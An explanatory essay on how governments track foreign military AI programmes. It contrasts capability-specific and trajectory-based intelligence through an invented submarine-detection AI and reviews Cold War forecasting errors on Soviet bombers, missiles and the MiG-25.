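# How governments track foreign military AI programmes: watching particular capabilities or judging the overall direction

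## Two ways to track a rival's military AI

A growing part of the intelligence that governments collect on each other's weapons concerns artificial intelligence, meaning software that steers drones, picks out targets, sorts sensor data or advises commanders. Agencies can study particular systems to work out what each one does now, or study the rival's whole effort to judge where it is heading. Most do some of both, but analysts and money are scarce, and the two approaches lead ministers to buy different things and make different mistakes.

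In an invented example, a navy is developing an AI called Heron to find submarines. Patrol aircraft drop strings of floating microphones into a strait, and Heron distinguishes the sounds of submarines from those of whales, weather and merchant ships. A neighbouring country sends six ageing submarines through that strait and wants to know how worried it should be about Heron.

One team of the neighbour's analysts has a buoy that a fishing boat hauled up, recordings from an exercise and what a contractor has told them. They report that the version of Heron now in service detects a submarine on battery power at about 8 kilometres in shallow water, roughly two times in three. It raises four or five false alarms a day, and it does badly in heavy rain and worse when a freighter passes overhead. The defence minister can act on this within the week by ordering captains to cross underneath merchant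 traffic, buying decoys and scheduling quieter pumps for the next refit. The report gives her almost no help with the bigger decision of whether to spend billions on new submarines that will serve from 2034 until the 2060s.

Another team works from budgets, job advertisements and doctrine manuals rather than buoys. These analysts know that the navy has moved Heron from a research institute into fleet command and tripled its library of labelled recordings in three years, and that Heron's error rate has halved twice. They judge, with moderate confidence, that Heron or its successor will watch the entire strait continuously by the early 2030s. The minister can weigh that forecast when deciding on the new submarines. She might cut the order, open talks, or pay for research on small uncrewed craft as insurance against a threat that may never arrive. But the forecast gives her nothing useful to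 tell a captain leaving port tonight.

The team with the buoy does **capability-specific intelligence**, which means collecting and analysing information about what a particular foreign system can do, how well it does it, and how to counter it. The team with the budgets does **trajectory-based intelligence**, which means assessing where a foreign programme as a whole is heading and how fast, based on its inputs, doctrine, organisation and rate of progress. Trajectory work relies heavily on indicators, which are observable signs, such as Heron's transfer to fleet command, that analysts choose in advance because a change in them would point to a development of interest. Officials seldom use either label, and write instead about threat modules, technical intelligence, estimates or technology trends. An outsider therefore has to look at what the analysts studied to tell which practice it was.

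Both teams describe only one side. Net assessment compares the strengths and weaknesses of two sides over the long term. The Pentagon set up an office for it in 1973 under the strategist Andrew Marshall. To judge how much a detection range of 8 kilometres matters, an analyst must also know how noisy the neighbour's submarines are, how its crews train, and which of the two navies can better afford another decade of competition. An analyst doing net assessment for the minister would need both teams' reports on Heron and an equally frank account of her own fleet, which her admirals may be less willing to provide.

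### Three older distinctions

Soldiers have long argued about whether to plan against what an enemy can do or what the enemy means to do. Capability-specific and trajectory-based work do not correspond neatly to these two approaches, because both teams mostly ask about capability, one in the present and the other in the future. Trajectory work does borrow from the study of intentions, since doctrine and budgets show what a leadership wants, but a navy can want Heron very much and still fail to build it. Examining the buoy can also reveal intentions. If the engineers trained Heron only on the engine noise of one country's submarines, that is fairly strong evidence of whom they have in mind. The US Department of Defense's *Acquisition Intelligence* (2020), a standing instruction on how intelligence should inform weapons purchases, defines a threat as an adversary's intention and capability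 together.

A secret is a fact that somebody knows and a spy could steal, while a mystery is something nobody can know yet, such as how a war will end. Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, which Geopolitic.ro (2024) quotes, classed an enemy's order of battle and intentions as secrets, and a leader's true beliefs as a mystery. Questions about Heron's capabilities and its direction can each involve secrets or mysteries. Next year's budget for the programme is a secret, of the sort trajectory analysts rely on. Whether Heron will work in 2032 is a mystery, even to its own engineers. Less obviously, so is its performance today in waters where its navy has never tried it, because nobody has measured it, which is often the case with trained software.

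The last pair is current reporting and estimates. Current reporting covers what happened this week. An intelligence estimate is a formal judgement by a government's agencies about something they do not directly know, often a forecast. The CIA set up an office for estimates in 1950, and Sherman Kent, who soon ran it, had orders to anticipate the events of the Cold War as well as analyse them (*Beacon and Warning*, 2018). Treverton (2018), a former chair of the US National Intelligence Council, which produces the American estimates, writes that the council usually tried to look ahead and always tried to set an issue in its broader context. That is similar to trajectory work. But agencies can also write an estimate about the range of a single missile, and a short current report that fifty engineers have changed employer may be the year's best evidence of a programme's trajectory.

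The distinction matters here mainly because of workload. A Hoover Institution publication, drawing on the 9/11 Commission, describes how demand for current intelligence pulled American analysts away from any broad assessment of al-Qaeda. By the time of the September 11 attacks, the agencies had produced no new national estimate on terrorism since 1995, only a perfunctory update in 1997. An assessment of a foreign AI programme's trajectory can be neglected in the same way, because a delay causes no immediate problems.

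### Why AI is hard to count

After Beijing's military parade in September 2025, the defence news site TWZ published *Can U.S. Intel Keep Up With China's Tsunami Of Weapons Developments?*, in which Timothy Heath of the RAND Corporation ranked weapons by how easily outsiders can watch them. Warships are hard to hide, and China builds them in only a few places. Missiles, directed-energy weapons and other high-technology systems are smaller and easier to conceal. Heath also thought American agencies could learn a good deal about a system once China had deployed it, but much less about one still in development.

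AI belongs at the far end of that ranking, partly because of size but also because its performance depends on software. The buoys, aircraft and computer racks look the same whether Heron finds two submarines in three or one in twenty, so a satellite photograph, which could settle an argument about a shipyard, can't show how well Heron works. Analysts can count chips to put an upper limit on the navy's computing power, but they still won't know what the navy does with it.

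Civilian and military work also overlap. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) give the example of consumer quadcopters, which were designed for aerial photography and hobbyists but which soldiers in Ukraine used for reconnaissance, artillery spotting and dropping small munitions. Similarly, a company that sells whale-tracking software to marine biologists may be doing half of Heron's research without any naval contract. This overlap makes it harder to count "military AI", but it also gives governments more to observe. Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that academic papers, patents and commercial activity give ample early warning of new technology, though it is difficult to sort. These sources help trajectory analysts more than analysts who watch particular capabilities, because published research is good evidence of where a field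 is going but reveals little about what is running on a particular aircraft.

A software update can change a system that is already in the field, whereas a submarine's hull is about as quiet in its tenth year as when it was built, apart from some wear. Heron could go from 8 kilometres to 13 overnight, or it could get worse, because retraining on new recordings sometimes damages a model's existing abilities. A report on an AI system's capabilities may therefore be out of date within months. Brad Bowman of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told TWZ that analysts should try to find out what each Chinese system can do and then accept that the answer may change quickly.

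Finally, demonstrations mislead. Robert Peters, a researcher on strategic deterrence, warned in the same article that nobody outside China could say how many of the systems on parade were real and how many were mock-ups. He mentioned a Chinese bomber that looks very much like the American B-2 but, according to the US Air Force, has no stealth characteristics. An AI capability can be easier to fake than an aircraft. A navy showing Heron to visiting officers could have three retired sonar operators in a back room secretly identify the contacts and send them to the screen. The visitors would see accurate results that Heron had not produced. Such deception leads watchers to overestimate a system. A rival could make them underestimate it simply by keeping the latest update off the network until a war.

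### From a threat report to a weapons budget

The US system is the easiest to follow because the government publishes its rules for using judgements about foreign weapons to decide what to buy. Those decisions involve a lot of money. In March 2016 the Pentagon expected to invest $1.6 trillion in 80 major weapons programmes, according to *Defense Intelligence* (2016), an audit for Congress by the US Government Accountability Office.

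Suppose the neighbour bought its new submarines by American rules. The office managing the purchase would meet intelligence analysts and testing staff in a Threat Steering Group to identify the performance the submarine must deliver, its essential components, and the foreign systems that could defeat it. Analysts would then prepare a Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) report. The Department of Defense's *Intelligence Support to the Adaptive Acquisition Framework (ISTAAF) Guidebook* (2021) makes this report the authoritative threat assessment for one specific programme. Analysts assemble it from a shared library of modules on foreign threats and explain each module's relevance to the weapon. For the largest programmes, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's central intelligence service, validates the report.

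Much of that work is capability-specific, but the Department of Defense instruction requires programmes to plan against the threat expected at least ten years after a weapon first becomes operational. For a submarine due in 2034, someone has to predict what Heron will be like in 2044, and a recovered buoy won't help with that. So even a system built around individual weapons depends on a judgement about trajectory, whether or not anyone has made that judgement carefully.

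The Pentagon used to keep these tasks in separate documents. GAO described a System Threat Assessment Report for each major programme, where "system" meant the American weapon. A set of Capstone Threat Assessments projected foreign capabilities 20 years ahead across whole areas of warfare and supplied most of the material for the programme reports. VOLT was then due to replace both.

Next, officials issue a public request for bids, known in the US as a request for proposal. For this they must compare the threat with what they want the weapon to do, and use the comparison to set engineering specifications that exceed the threat. If the VOLT puts Heron's detection range at 12 kilometres by 2044, a shipyard will price a hull quiet enough to counter that range. Designing for 15 kilometres instead might add more to the price than the whole intelligence effort cost.

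Weapon programmes take years, and the threat changes in the meantime. The US Department of Defense therefore uses critical intelligence parameters, which are thresholds in a foreign threat that would undermine a weapon programme if crossed. Analysts help the programme office choose the thresholds, and intelligence centres then monitor them. For the submarine, a threshold might be a rival's ability to detect its hull at more than 12 kilometres in shallow water. When an intelligence centre finds that a rival has crossed a threshold, it notifies the offices concerned, and the programme manager must convene a Configuration Steering Board to decide what to do. According to the department's guidebook, the intelligence behind these thresholds can lead to revised requirements, incremental upgrades or an entirely new programme. The department tells the armed services to compare the growth of the threat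 with the schedule of their own programme and to pay for upgrades before a breach happens.

Thresholds are sensible for radars and missiles, which improve in steps that an agency can usually see coming. They suit AI less well, because a threshold needs a quantity that someone can measure from outside, and Heron's range can be measured only when Heron is running against a submarine. An overnight update might take Heron past the threshold, and the change might come to light only in an exercise eight months later, when the hull is half built.

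Ordinary backlogs can also delay threat assessments. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2019) found that the Missile Defense Agency, which builds American interceptors, was getting its assessments late because a surge in foreign missile activity had overloaded the intelligence organisations just as they were moving to new threat products. GAO warned that the agency risked choosing weapons based on irrelevant or outdated information. It did not show that the agency had bought the wrong interceptor.

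The Pentagon began winding up its old joint process for setting weapons requirements in August 2025, but the U.S. Space Force's *Space Force Guidance Memorandum to SPFI 14-411 Space Force Acquisition Intelligence* (2026) keeps both the threat reports and the intelligence parameters. The Space Force also asks whoever sponsors a requirement to name the emerging technologies that would significantly degrade it if a rival fielded them. This partly addresses the Heron problem, because a sponsor can list "much better acoustic AI" as a danger even if they cannot put a range on it.

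### Research money

Intelligence is tied more loosely to research budgets, though a formal channel exists. The Department of Defense instruction directs the Pentagon's research chief to set up an intelligence cell that studies adversaries' capabilities and vulnerabilities, assesses American ones, follows global technology trends and identifies opportunities that warrant investment. Because the cell studies both sides, its work is a small net assessment, done close to the officials who fund research. The research chief must also review intelligence assessments of the advancing threat for any effect on research and development.

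Priority lists are the visible product of research policy. In November 2025 Emil Michael, who holds the research post, announced six critical technology areas (Defense Acquisition Magazine, 2026). A weapons programme has its own threat report, but outsiders can't easily tell how much of a priority list comes from intelligence about a rival, how much from industrial policy, and how much from work the laboratories were already doing.

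Shock may cause the largest shifts in research funding. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, and the United States created the Advanced Research Projects Agency the following year. Langan Riekhof and Lin stress that the launch surprised Americans because a country they thought backward had done it first, not because it had seemed technically impossible. As a capability, Sputnik was just a metal sphere with a radio transmitter. Washington reacted to what the launch suggested about where Soviet technology was heading, and it made that judgement within months, under political pressure, from one very public event.

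### How a report becomes a rival's response

The neighbour's minister reads her two reports, orders quieter submarines and funds the uncrewed craft. Her budget is mostly public, and analysts across the strait notice the growing undersea force and advise their own minister that Heron needs more buoys and a bigger training effort. A year later the neighbour's analysts see Heron's expansion and conclude that their forecast was right, which it was, partly because their minister had acted on it.

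This is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and prompt it to respond, even if neither is aggressive or stupid. The political scientist John Herz introduced the term in 1950. Robert Jervis, who developed the idea in the 1970s, argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and neither side can tell the other's defensive weapons from offensive ones. The second condition clearly applies to Heron, because the same software that guards a home strait could hunt the submarines an opponent relies on for nuclear retaliation, and inspecting a buoy would not reveal which use its owners plan.

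Bowman told TWZ that the more prudent course for Washington is to assume that Beijing means what it says and is sprinting towards forces that could take Taiwan. This is reasonable advice for one government, but an official in Beijing can give the same advice about Washington. Caution then makes the rivalry worse, because both governments buy more weapons.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years before American intelligence had expected it to. Langan Riekhof and Lin count the surprise as one of several influences that pushed the United States towards thermonuclear weapons. They are right to count it as only one, since the scientific idea already existed and had advocates.

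Both kinds of intelligence can worsen the dilemma. Trajectory work is arguably more to blame, since it deals in futures the rival has not yet chosen. Its forecasts can also justify bigger responses: a forecast of a strait under constant watch justifies a new fleet, while a report on rain and freighters justifies some decoys. But a modest trajectory judgement can calm people whom a parade has frightened, and a capability report based on a faked demonstration can start a panic by itself. Analysts of either kind may go wrong by assuming that the rival thinks as they do. Langan Riekhof and Lin, citing Jervis, warn about this habit, known as mirror-imaging, in exercises where officials play a foreign government they know little about.

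A country may respond to a rival by lowering its safety standards as well as by building more weapons. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that people in the AI industry use a supposed arms race with China to justify lower safety thresholds for military AI, and that this may weaken the United States by leaving it with systems that adversaries can exploit. If this is right, belief in a race can do harm before the rival has responded. In the strait example, the minister might approve a poorly tested decoy controller because Heron is coming, then lose a submarine because of a flaw in the controller's software.

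Judging what either practice has done for a government starts with what its agencies actually tracked, which may be a system, a programme, or some of each under another name. The next question is how wrong they were, and in which direction. Overestimates tend to lead governments to buy weapons against a threat that never comes, while underestimates leave forces exposed and budgets vulnerable to the next shock. The size of the error is usually unclear until hard evidence appears, such as an opened archive or a captured machine. That is one reason to start with the Cold War misjudgements of Soviet bombers, missiles and the MiG-25 fighter before turning to AI programmes and to what Congress now orders American agencies to watch. The last and hardest question is what the judgement changed in purchases, in research and in the rival's behaviour. Ministers rarely buy a submarine for a single reason,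 and an intelligence report that agrees with what the navy already wanted will get more credit than it deserves.

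## Soviet bombers, missiles and the MiG-25, 1955 to 1976

In the mid-1950s American analysts knew very little about Soviet long-range weapons. Few spies survived in the Soviet Union, foreigners could not travel near the bases, and the Soviet military showed new equipment mainly at its own parades. Washington still had to decide every year how many bombers and missiles to buy, so analysts projected what they could not see, and later counts showed that their projections were far off.

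### From ten bombers to a forecast of 700

The Soviet Air Force first displayed the M-4, a four-engined jet bomber that NATO called the Bison, in 1954. At an air display in Moscow the following year, observers concluded from the number of Bisons going past that at least 20 were flying. *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, an official CIA history, says the pilots apparently tricked them by flying the same 10 aircraft, probably all the Bisons in existence, around the reviewing stand in different formations. Analysts allowed for other aircraft being under repair, so 20 in the air suggested up to 40 in all, which looked like a crash programme at such an early stage.

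In March 1956 the US agencies formally estimated that the Soviet Union would have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears in service by mid-1959. The Bear was a propeller-driven heavy bomber that had appeared in July 1955. In 1954 the agencies had forecast about 100 jet heavy bombers by the same date. They put the current force at about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, so by their own figures about nine-tenths of the predicted fleet did not yet exist.

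They arrived at the rest partly by inferring what Soviet leaders must want. They reasoned that Moscow would think it essential to be able to hit American nuclear forces and would have to rely on aircraft until its missiles matured, so it would put substantial effort into long-range bombers. Each step was plausible. The drafters also warned, near the front of the document, that they could not be confident of the result and that Moscow might choose to concentrate on missiles, which is roughly what it did.

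Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a study of the CIA's record, that the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150 heavy bombers, plus 50 configured as tankers. US intelligence agencies' forecasts were worse for tankers than for bombers. In 1954 they predicted that the Soviet Air Force would have 850 tankers by 1959, although it had no experience of refuelling in flight. It never acquired more than about 70.

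The forecasts caused a public outcry over a "bomber gap". In the summer of 1956 Congress voted the Air Force roughly $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested, largely for B-52 bombers. That July the U-2, a new high-altitude spy plane, photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases. The US Air Force had claimed that the Soviets had almost 100 Bisons, but the photographs showed none. The White House used this evidence to turn down Air Force requests for more bombers, but it could not publish the pictures without revealing the flights. Eisenhower therefore continued to be criticised for playing down the threat, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012).

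Even then, the forecast of future Soviet bomber numbers took longer to correct than the count of existing bombers, because a photograph of an empty airfield in 1956 could not rule out a full one in 1959. The projections came close to the actual numbers only in 1958, after CIA analysts had studied the Soviet aircraft factories in detail.

### The missile gap

By then American intelligence agencies were making a bigger error, about Soviet missiles. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to North America, and in October it launched Sputnik. Until then, American estimates had put the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which Garthoff considers fairly accurate. In December 1957, in what he calls a somewhat panicked reaction, the agencies forecast 100 missiles in the field by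 mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961.

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this by announcing in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact in a paper that June, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history by Parkinson and Potter. But test flights suggested a slower programme. A panel of engineers and officers led by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft had expected 20 to 30 more flights between November 1958 and July 1959. When it met again in August, it learned of only 15. The panel judged the pace "deliberate", so the agencies dropped the idea of a crash programme from their next estimates.

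Those estimates were still far too high because of how analysts converted the pace of the missile programme into a number of missiles. Nobody had identified an ICBM launch site outside the test range. Analysts based the low end of their forecast on the output of one assumed factory and the high end on two. Their strongest evidence was the continued testing of the SS-6, which misled them into assuming that the Soviet Union would deploy the rocket in large numbers. The SS-6 weighed about 500,000 pounds and burned a super-cooled fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. It was an excellent space launcher but an awkward weapon, and Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a handful and wait for a smaller missile.

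This table compares the main forecasts with the numbers analysts later established. The ICBM rows draw on Garthoff, on Parkinson and Potter, and on the September 1961 estimate discussed below.

| Date of estimate | What the agencies forecast | Forecast | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1956 | Heavy bombers, mid-1959 | 700 | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers |
| December 1957 | ICBMs, mid-1961 | Up to 500 | 4 |
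| February 1960 | ICBMs on launchers, mid-1961 | 140–200 | 4 |
| February 1960 | ICBMs on launchers, mid-1963 | 350–450 (Air Force: 640) | 91 |
| August 1960 | ICBMs, mid-1963 | 400 (Air Force: 700; Army and Navy: 200) | 91 |
| June 1961 | ICBMs, mid-1963 | 150–300 (Air Force: 550) | 91 |
| September 1961 | ICBM launchers, at the time | 10–25 (Air Force: about 50 in mid-1961) | 4 in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | ICBM launchers, mid-1963 | 75–125 (Air Force: about 250) | 91 |

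Some CIA analysts were uneasy well before 1961. Roland Inlow, who ran the agency's missile branch, used information from American missile contractors to work out what a force of 500 Soviet ICBMs would require. He concluded that it would take as many as half a million construction workers and numerous factories, and he could find no sign of them. By April 1960 an interagency group had checked about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. Air Force intelligence took the lack of evidence as proof that American collection was missing things. Neither side could refute the other, because U-2 pilots had never photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down Francis Gary Powers's U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, and the flights ended.

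The estimate of August 1960 contained 36 dissenting footnotes. Parkinson and Potter write that the footnotes supported the short-term interests of the individual services. The Air Force, which owned America's bombers and ICBMs, gave the highest figures. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest and came closest to the truth. Their accuracy is weak evidence that they had better analysts, because low figures also served their interests.

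Interests alone don't explain why the CIA's estimates were also too high. Garthoff puts much of the blame on worst-case assumptions, the habit of estimating the most dangerous plausible threat instead of the most likely one. Analysts believed that an underestimate could end in defeat, while an overestimate would only lead to spending too much on defence, and most officials given that choice would rather overestimate. But Garthoff points out that nobody in Washington ever asked directly which of the two threats policy should be based on. That was a decision for elected leaders, and intelligence officers sometimes made it for them by adjusting an estimate. He also argues that analysts treated Soviet plans as fixed and almost never considered that Moscow might be reacting to what the United States built.

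### What satellites could count

In August 1960, about two and a half weeks after the estimate with the 36 footnotes, an American satellite returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space. A mission that December photographed an ICBM site for the first time. By the summer of 1961, the pictures were sharp enough for interpreters to identify missile complexes under construction.

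Other sources made the small numbers believable. Oleg Penkovskiy, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for the CIA and the British, told his handlers in spring 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax, but warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. Evidence from the test range showed that engineers were working on two smaller missiles. One had exploded during a launch in October 1960, killing many people.

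In September 1961 the agencies issued *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has since published. They now put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 ICBM launchers able to fire on the United States, which was still too high. The upper figure allowed for launch complexes they might have missed, since American intelligence had covered only a little over half of the likely deployment areas.

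The agencies also forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the later count was 91. Analysts could see some sites under construction, had a fair idea of how many more were likely, and knew that a complex took perhaps two years to build. Inlow had earlier had no building sites to start from, but these analysts could project from work already begun, with some allowance for what they had missed. They declined to give any figure beyond mid-1963, partly because they thought Soviet leaders might not have settled on one themselves.

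Satellites also made the agencies more confident in their estimate of medium-range missiles. The September estimate put 250 to 300 launchers within range of Europe and other nearby targets, about the same number as in June. The Soviet Union had many missiles in 1961, but few could reach America.

### What the forecasts did to the arsenals

After Sputnik the Eisenhower administration sped up its missile programmes, and in the 1960 election John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap. In March 1961 he asked Congress for ten more submarines carrying Polaris missiles and for the capacity to build Minuteman ICBMs twice as fast. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had already told reporters in February that he saw no gap, so forecasts of one can't fully explain the requests. Kennedy had made promises, and both weapons were attractive in their own right because they were hard to destroy in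 a surprise attack.

Gresham, writing for the Warfare History Network, says Strategic Air Command pressed for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles when McNamara had to rely on estimates of Soviet growth to size the force. The United States eventually deployed 1,000, more than ten times the number of ICBM launchers the Soviet Union had in mid-1963. Most of the construction took place after September 1961. McNamara said in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans the country would not have needed such a large arsenal. He blamed poor intelligence more than the dates support, because he had a much better estimate more than a year before the first Minutemen went on alert.

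Khrushchev had exaggerated his missile force partly to deter the United States while he was weak, but this helped provoke an American build-up that left him weaker still. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was far ahead. A year later Khrushchev was shipping medium-range missiles to Cuba, within range of American cities. Historians give several reasons for that decision, including the defence of Cuba and, usually, the shortage of ICBMs in the Soviet Union.

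Soviet ICBM numbers levelled off at 209 launchers between 1963 and 1965, then rose steeply. The Air Force had forecast 1,450 for mid-1966, and Garthoff notes that the Soviet Union reached that figure in 1971. This does not vindicate the forecast, because the Soviet decisions behind those launchers came later and under different circumstances, which included the American force. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* says that forecasters in the 1960s failed to recognise the sacrifices Soviet leaders would make to match or exceed American missile deployments. An inflated forecast may therefore have contributed to the later threat, through the same security dilemma that the navy's submarine hunters ran into. How much it contributed is unknowable, because Soviet generals had wanted more missiles all along.

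### Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts

By 1970 many American critics of the arms race believed that Washington always overestimated the Soviet Union and then built against its own exaggerations. To test this, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter collected every long-term prediction of Soviet missile and bomber numbers in the defense secretary's annual statements to Congress from 1962 onwards. *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter, 1974) compares 51 of these predictions with what the Soviet Union actually deployed. Wohlstetter preferred the statements to the intelligence estimates because they gave precise numbers and because defense secretaries used them to justify budgets. One of those secretaries, Robert McNamara, had also said that the top of his range was higher than anything in the national estimates.

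Each prediction had a low and a high figure. The low figure never exceeded the later count, the midpoint exceeded it in 2 of 51 cases, and the high figure exceeded it in only 9. For ICBMs, the midpoint averaged 67 per cent of the number the Soviet Union deployed. For submarine-launched missiles, it averaged 74 per cent.

Those averages make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because many of the missiles were already in place or under construction at the time of the prediction. Wohlstetter therefore looked separately at missiles that the Soviet Union had not yet started to build. Among these, the actual increase in ICBMs was about three times the predicted one, and the increase in submarine missiles was about double. The official figures for launchers already under construction were off by only 2 or 3 per cent. Satellites had made those launchers almost routine to count, but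 had done little to help predict what the Soviet Union would start building next.

Wohlstetter had two main explanations. Officials embarrassed by overestimating Soviet missiles during the missile gap now tended to estimate too low, and many Americans assumed that Soviet leaders shared their own view that a few hundred missiles were enough to deter an attack. Each pause in construction then looked like the end of the programme. In January 1968 the defense secretary reported that the number of Soviet launchers had risen from 340 to 720 in a single year, and predicted a slowdown. Wohlstetter also observed that the missile gap concerned only ICBMs. In the same years American officials underestimated the medium-range missiles aimed at Europe by about as much as they overestimated the ICBMs.

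His figures show that the forecasts were not always too high. They are weaker evidence of how often forecasts run low. The 51 predictions concern only four kinds of weapon and overlap heavily in time, so a single misjudgement (that Moscow would settle for a smaller ICBM force than Washington's) produced many of the errors. The period also begins just after the two famous overestimates, so the sample excludes them.

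Most of the published replies made other arguments. A writer in The New York Review of Books countered that over twenty years the Soviet threat had rarely exceeded the estimated worst case, and that pessimistic officials treated worst cases as probable and demanded money to meet them. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Wohlstetter's table for missile and bomber numbers between 1962 and 1972, though it fits the 1950s much better. The second concerns how politicians use a range of estimates, and a forecaster whose midpoint is too low can still supply a frightening top figure.

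In a 1975 article, the former Pentagon official Paul C. Warnke compared the superpowers to apes on a treadmill and proposed that Washington suspend some of its programmes to see whether Moscow responded in kind. He didn't dispute the numbers. *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*, by his grandson (Warnke, 2019), explains that the elder Warnke thought it senseless to pursue a numerical lead because neither side could gain anything by having one. If he was right, an error of several hundred missiles in either direction should have changed little, and the damage came from politicians who believed that such a difference mattered.

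Wohlstetter also questioned whether frightening estimates lead to bigger budgets. A big enough threat can make a response look futile, as McNamara argued when he opposed a nationwide missile defence, and an underestimate can encourage a government to start an ambitious programme. Wohlstetter added that American spending on strategic weapons had fallen almost continuously from a plateau between 1956 and 1961. This decline is good evidence against a spiral that never stops, but the plateau coincides almost exactly with the years of the bomber and missile gaps, so those two scares may still have been expensive.

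### Team B

By the mid-1970s, some of President Ford's outside intelligence advisers had concluded that the national estimates were understating Soviet strength. They asked for a competing analysis. William Colby, then director of the CIA, put them off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. Three outside groups examined the same evidence as government analysts. Two studied technical questions, and the third, which became famous as Team B, studied Soviet objectives.

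The historian Richard Pipes led Team B. Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976), states that the organisers chose members known to take a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The team had at most twelve weeks. It concluded that the estimates had relied too much on "hard" data from satellites and sensors and had neglected Soviet doctrine, and that analysts had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders shared American ideas about nuclear war.

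They also complained that government analysts examined each Soviet weapon in isolation, found that it was not decisive, and so missed the cumulative effect of the build-up. This complaint bears directly on the choice between watching systems and judging a programme. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of the report, argues that some of the same faults persist in American assessments today. The criticism is sound, and Wohlstetter's ICBM figures show the harm such faults could do.

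Team B's own projections were no better. Its members thought the Soviet Union believed it could fight and win a nuclear war, and warned that the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983. They forecast perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. Although they had no evidence that the Soviet navy had found a new way to detect submarines without sound, they suggested that it might have deployed one. The Air Force had reasoned similarly in 1960 about launch sites it had not found.

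The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed the exercise in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). It supported the idea of outside criticism and thought the two technical groups had been useful, but found that the choice of members for the group on Soviet objectives had settled the result in advance. In separate views, Senator Gary Hart argued that worst-case analysis can be useful but should not be the main basis of a national estimate, in which the director of the CIA owes the president a judgement of what is likely.

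Later work suggests that the pessimists overestimated the quality of Soviet missiles as well as their number. Many Americans in the late 1970s feared a "window of vulnerability", a period when accurate Soviet missiles could destroy most American ICBMs in their silos. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, concluded in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that the United States had seriously overestimated the missiles and that the window never existed. He also cites projections of as many as 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, more than twice the actual number. Over about thirty years, American forecasts of Soviet strategic forces were much too high, then much too low, then too high again.

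### A fighter judged by its shape

American analysts also misjudged the MiG-25, but this time the aircraft existed and they had pictures of it. The Soviet Union began setting speed records with the new jet in 1965 and showed it in public near Moscow in July 1967. The aircraft, which NATO named Foxbat, had two enormous engines, twin tails and a large wing.

The MiG-25's records were real, but analysts inferred the wrong design from them. A large wing usually helps a fighter to turn if the aircraft is light. An American company building an aircraft to fly at three times the speed of sound would have used titanium, which is light and withstands heat, as Lockheed had done for its fast spy planes. Analysts assumed the Soviets had done the same and concluded that the MiG-25 was an agile fighter that could outrun anything in the West and probably outfight it too. In 1973 the US Secretary of the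 Air Force, Robert Seamans, called it probably the best interceptor in production anywhere.

On 6 September 1976 a Soviet pilot, Viktor Belenko, left a training flight, dropped low to avoid radar and landed his MiG-25 at Hakodate's civilian airport in northern Japan. An American working paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Japan* (1976) records that specialists finished examining the aircraft at the site on 22 September. By November, Time's *Bonanza or Bust?* (1976) was reporting that they considered it poor in many respects.

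The MiG-25 was built largely of steel. Santa Clara University's *Overestimating the Rivals* explains that this made it extremely heavy and much less manoeuvrable than the West had believed. It needed its large wing to lift the weight. The press found the radar's vacuum tubes funny, but the radar was powerful enough to burn through a bomber's jamming. HistoryNet gives the radar's range as barely 56 miles and adds that it could not detect targets below about 500 metres. Soviet designers had built the aircraft to climb quickly and shoot down a high-flying American bomber, the B-70, which never entered service. It was quite good at that job, so Seamans was less wrong than he looked, but it was a mistake to think the aircraft could do a different one.

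It is doubtful that the United States built the F-15 fighter because of the MiG-25, although popular accounts often say so. The US Air Force began studying a new fighter in 1965, two years before the MiG-25's public display, and companies' first designs were already very fast. In April 1965, North Vietnamese pilots in old, subsonic MiG-17s had shot down two much faster American F-105s. The main American fighter over Vietnam, the F-4, was heavy, had no built-in gun in its early versions, and relied on missiles that often missed. The F-15 has a gun, a canopy with a good view behind, a big wing for its weight and very powerful engines. Pilots returning from Vietnam wanted all of these features, and none of them is much use for chasing a MiG-25 in a straight line. The Air Force also badly wanted to avoid having to buy a Navy design.

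The MiG-25 still had some effect on the F-15. The Air Force asked for bids in September 1968 and chose McDonnell Douglas in December 1969, so it set the requirements and defended the budget when fear of the MiG-25 was greatest. A top speed of 2.5 times the speed of sound and a radar able to pick out distant targets both made sense against the Soviet aircraft. The top speed was expensive, and critics inside the Pentagon argued at the time that pilots would hardly ever use it. The Vietnam War would probably have led to a new fighter anyway, but the MiG-25 probably made the F-15 faster, more expensive and easier to get through Congress.

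### The cost of putting each error right

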